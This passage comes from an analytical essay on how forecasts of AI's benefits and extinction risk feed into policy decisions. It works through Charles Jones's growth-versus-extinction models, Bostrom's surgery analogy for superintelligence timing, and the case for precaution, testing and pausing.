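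Track records are a slightly better guide to benefits, because people would be alive to score a forecast of a cure. But the thought experiment applies to any event a forecaster considers rare, including a sudden tenfold rise in incomes.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on them. Harms have milestones too, such as losses from cybercrime. Their argument therefore supports trusting forecasts of moderate outcomes more than forecasts of extreme ones, whether good or bad.

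Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that forecasts of AI's harms and benefits carry different burdens of proof. Advocates use high estimates of existential risk to justify limiting people's freedom, for example by restricting the release of open AI models, and a liberal state shouldn't do that based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Companies may write software whether or not the state believes AI will lead to cures. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor say they would examine low estimates of risk just as closely if people used them to justify restrictions.

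This is a coherent view about who has to justify what, but it gives no reason to think the risk is low. It also covers only some decisions. A government that subsidises data centres because it expects AI to cure cancer is relying on a benefit forecast, and taxpayers who reject that forecast still have to pay. And if AI is dangerous, leaving it unrestricted exposes people to a risk they didn't choose.

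Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One commenter asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The commenter agreed, but wanted those policies to help if the risk is high as well. A policy that passes both tests is easy to choose, but the tests don't help with the policies people argue about, which do good only if the risk is high and do damage if it is low.

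Another commenter pointed out that the risk depends on what people do about it. If everyone expects engineers to deflect an asteroid, the chance that it hits Earth is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. With AI, it is hard to define what would happen without any safety work, because companies also need their systems to be controllable in order to sell them. As with Amodei's objection to fixed odds of disaster, the better response is to forecast the outcomes of each policy separately, rather than to conclude, as the commenter did, that probabilities are useless here.

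People who make a decision without stating a probability still rely on one. With Maria's values, approving the release makes sense only if the risk is below 4 percent. If she accepts a risk of 2 percent, approval makes sense only if the chance of the benefit is above 20 percent. An official who distrusts every forecast can still ask whether each probability seems more likely to be above or below its threshold.

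### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones has modelled how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In the first model of Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, a society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. The society should continue as long as

δ × v ≤ g

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. Jones sets g at 10 percent and tries values of 1 and 2 percent for δ, which he calls "completely made up".

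At 2 percent, the yearly cost is 2 × 6 = 12 percent of consumption, which is more than the 10 percent gain, so the society should never start. At 1 percent, the cost is 6 percent, so it should start and continue until v has risen to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Jones represents this with γ, which is higher when money loses value faster.

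| γ | Years of running AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

All three rows assume the same growth and the same yearly risk. Only the values differ, as with the two ministers, and they change the acceptable total risk from 2 percent to 33 percent.

In a second model, the society takes the whole risk at once. With γ at 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent a year. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent, because people who are already very rich gain little from consuming more. But if AI also halved the death rate, growth of 10 percent would justify a risk of up to 29 percent, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does and are measured in the same units as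 the lives at stake.

With γ at 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the reverse problem about existential risk, where giving extinction an almost infinite negative value makes even a tiny probability of it outweigh everything else. Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God is, has the same structure. In all these cases the extreme value determines the conclusion, so a better reference class wouldn't change it.

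Jones calls the benefits and the extinction risk correlated, because the AI that could greatly raise living standards is also the most likely to threaten humanity. His first model assumes that the AI works. If it instead had only a 50 percent chance of working, and otherwise brought neither growth nor danger, the expected gain and the expected loss from starting would both be halved, so the decision would stay the same.

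The decision can change if a forecaster applies her doubt to only one side. If she halves a yearly risk of 2 percent but leaves growth at 10 percent, then with γ at 1 the model's advice changes from never starting the AI to running it for 40 years. If the risk is 1 percent and she halves only the growth, the gain of 5 percent falls below the expected loss of 6 percent, and she rejects an AI the model would otherwise favour. In these cases, whether she applies the capability constraint from earlier determines whether she is advised never to start the AI or to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

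### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He argues that everyone alive today will die without superintelligence, so forgoing a dangerous launch would not keep them safe.

His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence arrives without a catastrophe, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

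(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. Bostrom presents it as a result about life expectancy under these assumptions and draws no policy recommendation from it.

In the model, the benefit is certain once people avoid the catastrophe. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent. If a safe superintelligence instead had a 1 percent chance of delivering the 1,400 years and otherwise left life expectancy at 40, the average would be 53.6 years and the threshold would be 25 percent.

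Whether doubt should change the threshold for acceptable risk depends on what the doubt is about. Doubt that anyone will ever build superintelligence leaves the threshold where it was, because it lowers the forecasts of benefits and harms together, but doubt about clinical trials is a good reason to accept less risk, because it mostly affects the forecast of cures.

Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts it by about 2 percentage points, but about 2.5 percent of people die in the meantime, most of whom would have survived the launch. The gain and the loss almost cancel, so the best wait is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is 9.4 years. Discounting future years of life by 3 percent a year lengthens the two waits to 2.6 and 11.3 years.

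These results cover only people alive now and depend mainly on the length and quality of their lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that most people also care about future generations. He adds that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a step. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that the choice of ethical framework determines the answer. Bostrom replied that he had worked out in earlier papers what follows from counting future people, and that examining one moral position at a time is normal in philosophy.

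The complaint is largely right, but readers who care about future generations can reject the 97 percent threshold without raising their estimate of the risk.

Giving the future more weight doesn't always favour caution. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and γ at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't change death rates. If AI halves them, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too.

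### What precaution can still claim

A modest probability can justify a lot of caution. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, finds that in most of his scenarios this justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if future generations are given no weight. His March 2025 draft compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

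Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending against catastrophes. The right amount still depends on whether the spending works. But people who want more spending can make their case with a risk of 1 percent, so they don't need to find a reference class that yields 20 percent.

Irreversible harm is a separate reason for caution. Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman, who show that delaying a transformative technology can be best when some of its harms can't be undone. A society that delays an AI system can usually release it later, but it can't reverse an extinction. Delay also does irreversible harm to people who die before a cure arrives. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at about 170,000 a day.

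Waiting is most valuable when it brings information. Suppose Maria and Tom learn that the 2 percent risk combines two possibilities. There is a 90 percent chance that the system is fairly safe, with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and a 10 percent chance that it has a flaw that raises the risk to 11 percent. A test would show whether it has the flaw. If they test first, both would release the system if it is fairly safe and refuse to release it if it is flawed.

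| | Release now | Refuse | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | +2 | 0 | +2.7 |
| Tom | −2 | 0 | +0.9 |

Before the test, Maria and Tom disagreed about what to do. Now both prefer to wait, provided that Maria loses less than 0.7 from the delay and Tom loses less than 0.9. Both still put the overall risk at 2 percent, and neither has changed the value they assign to a catastrophe.

Real tests are less reliable than this one. Bostrom models tests that usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, and finds that they still improve the expected outcome. He expects a pause to help most once the system exists and researchers can study it directly. Houlden (2024) adds the option of pausing to Jones's model in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*. According to an August 2025 correction, the original code missed some of the best solutions, and pausing is the best choice in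 some cases.

A pause can also backfire. Bostrom warns that development could move to military programmes or less careful countries, or that faster chips could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Anyone who cites these dangers is forecasting the harms of a pause and should choose reference classes for those harms as carefully as for the harms of AI.
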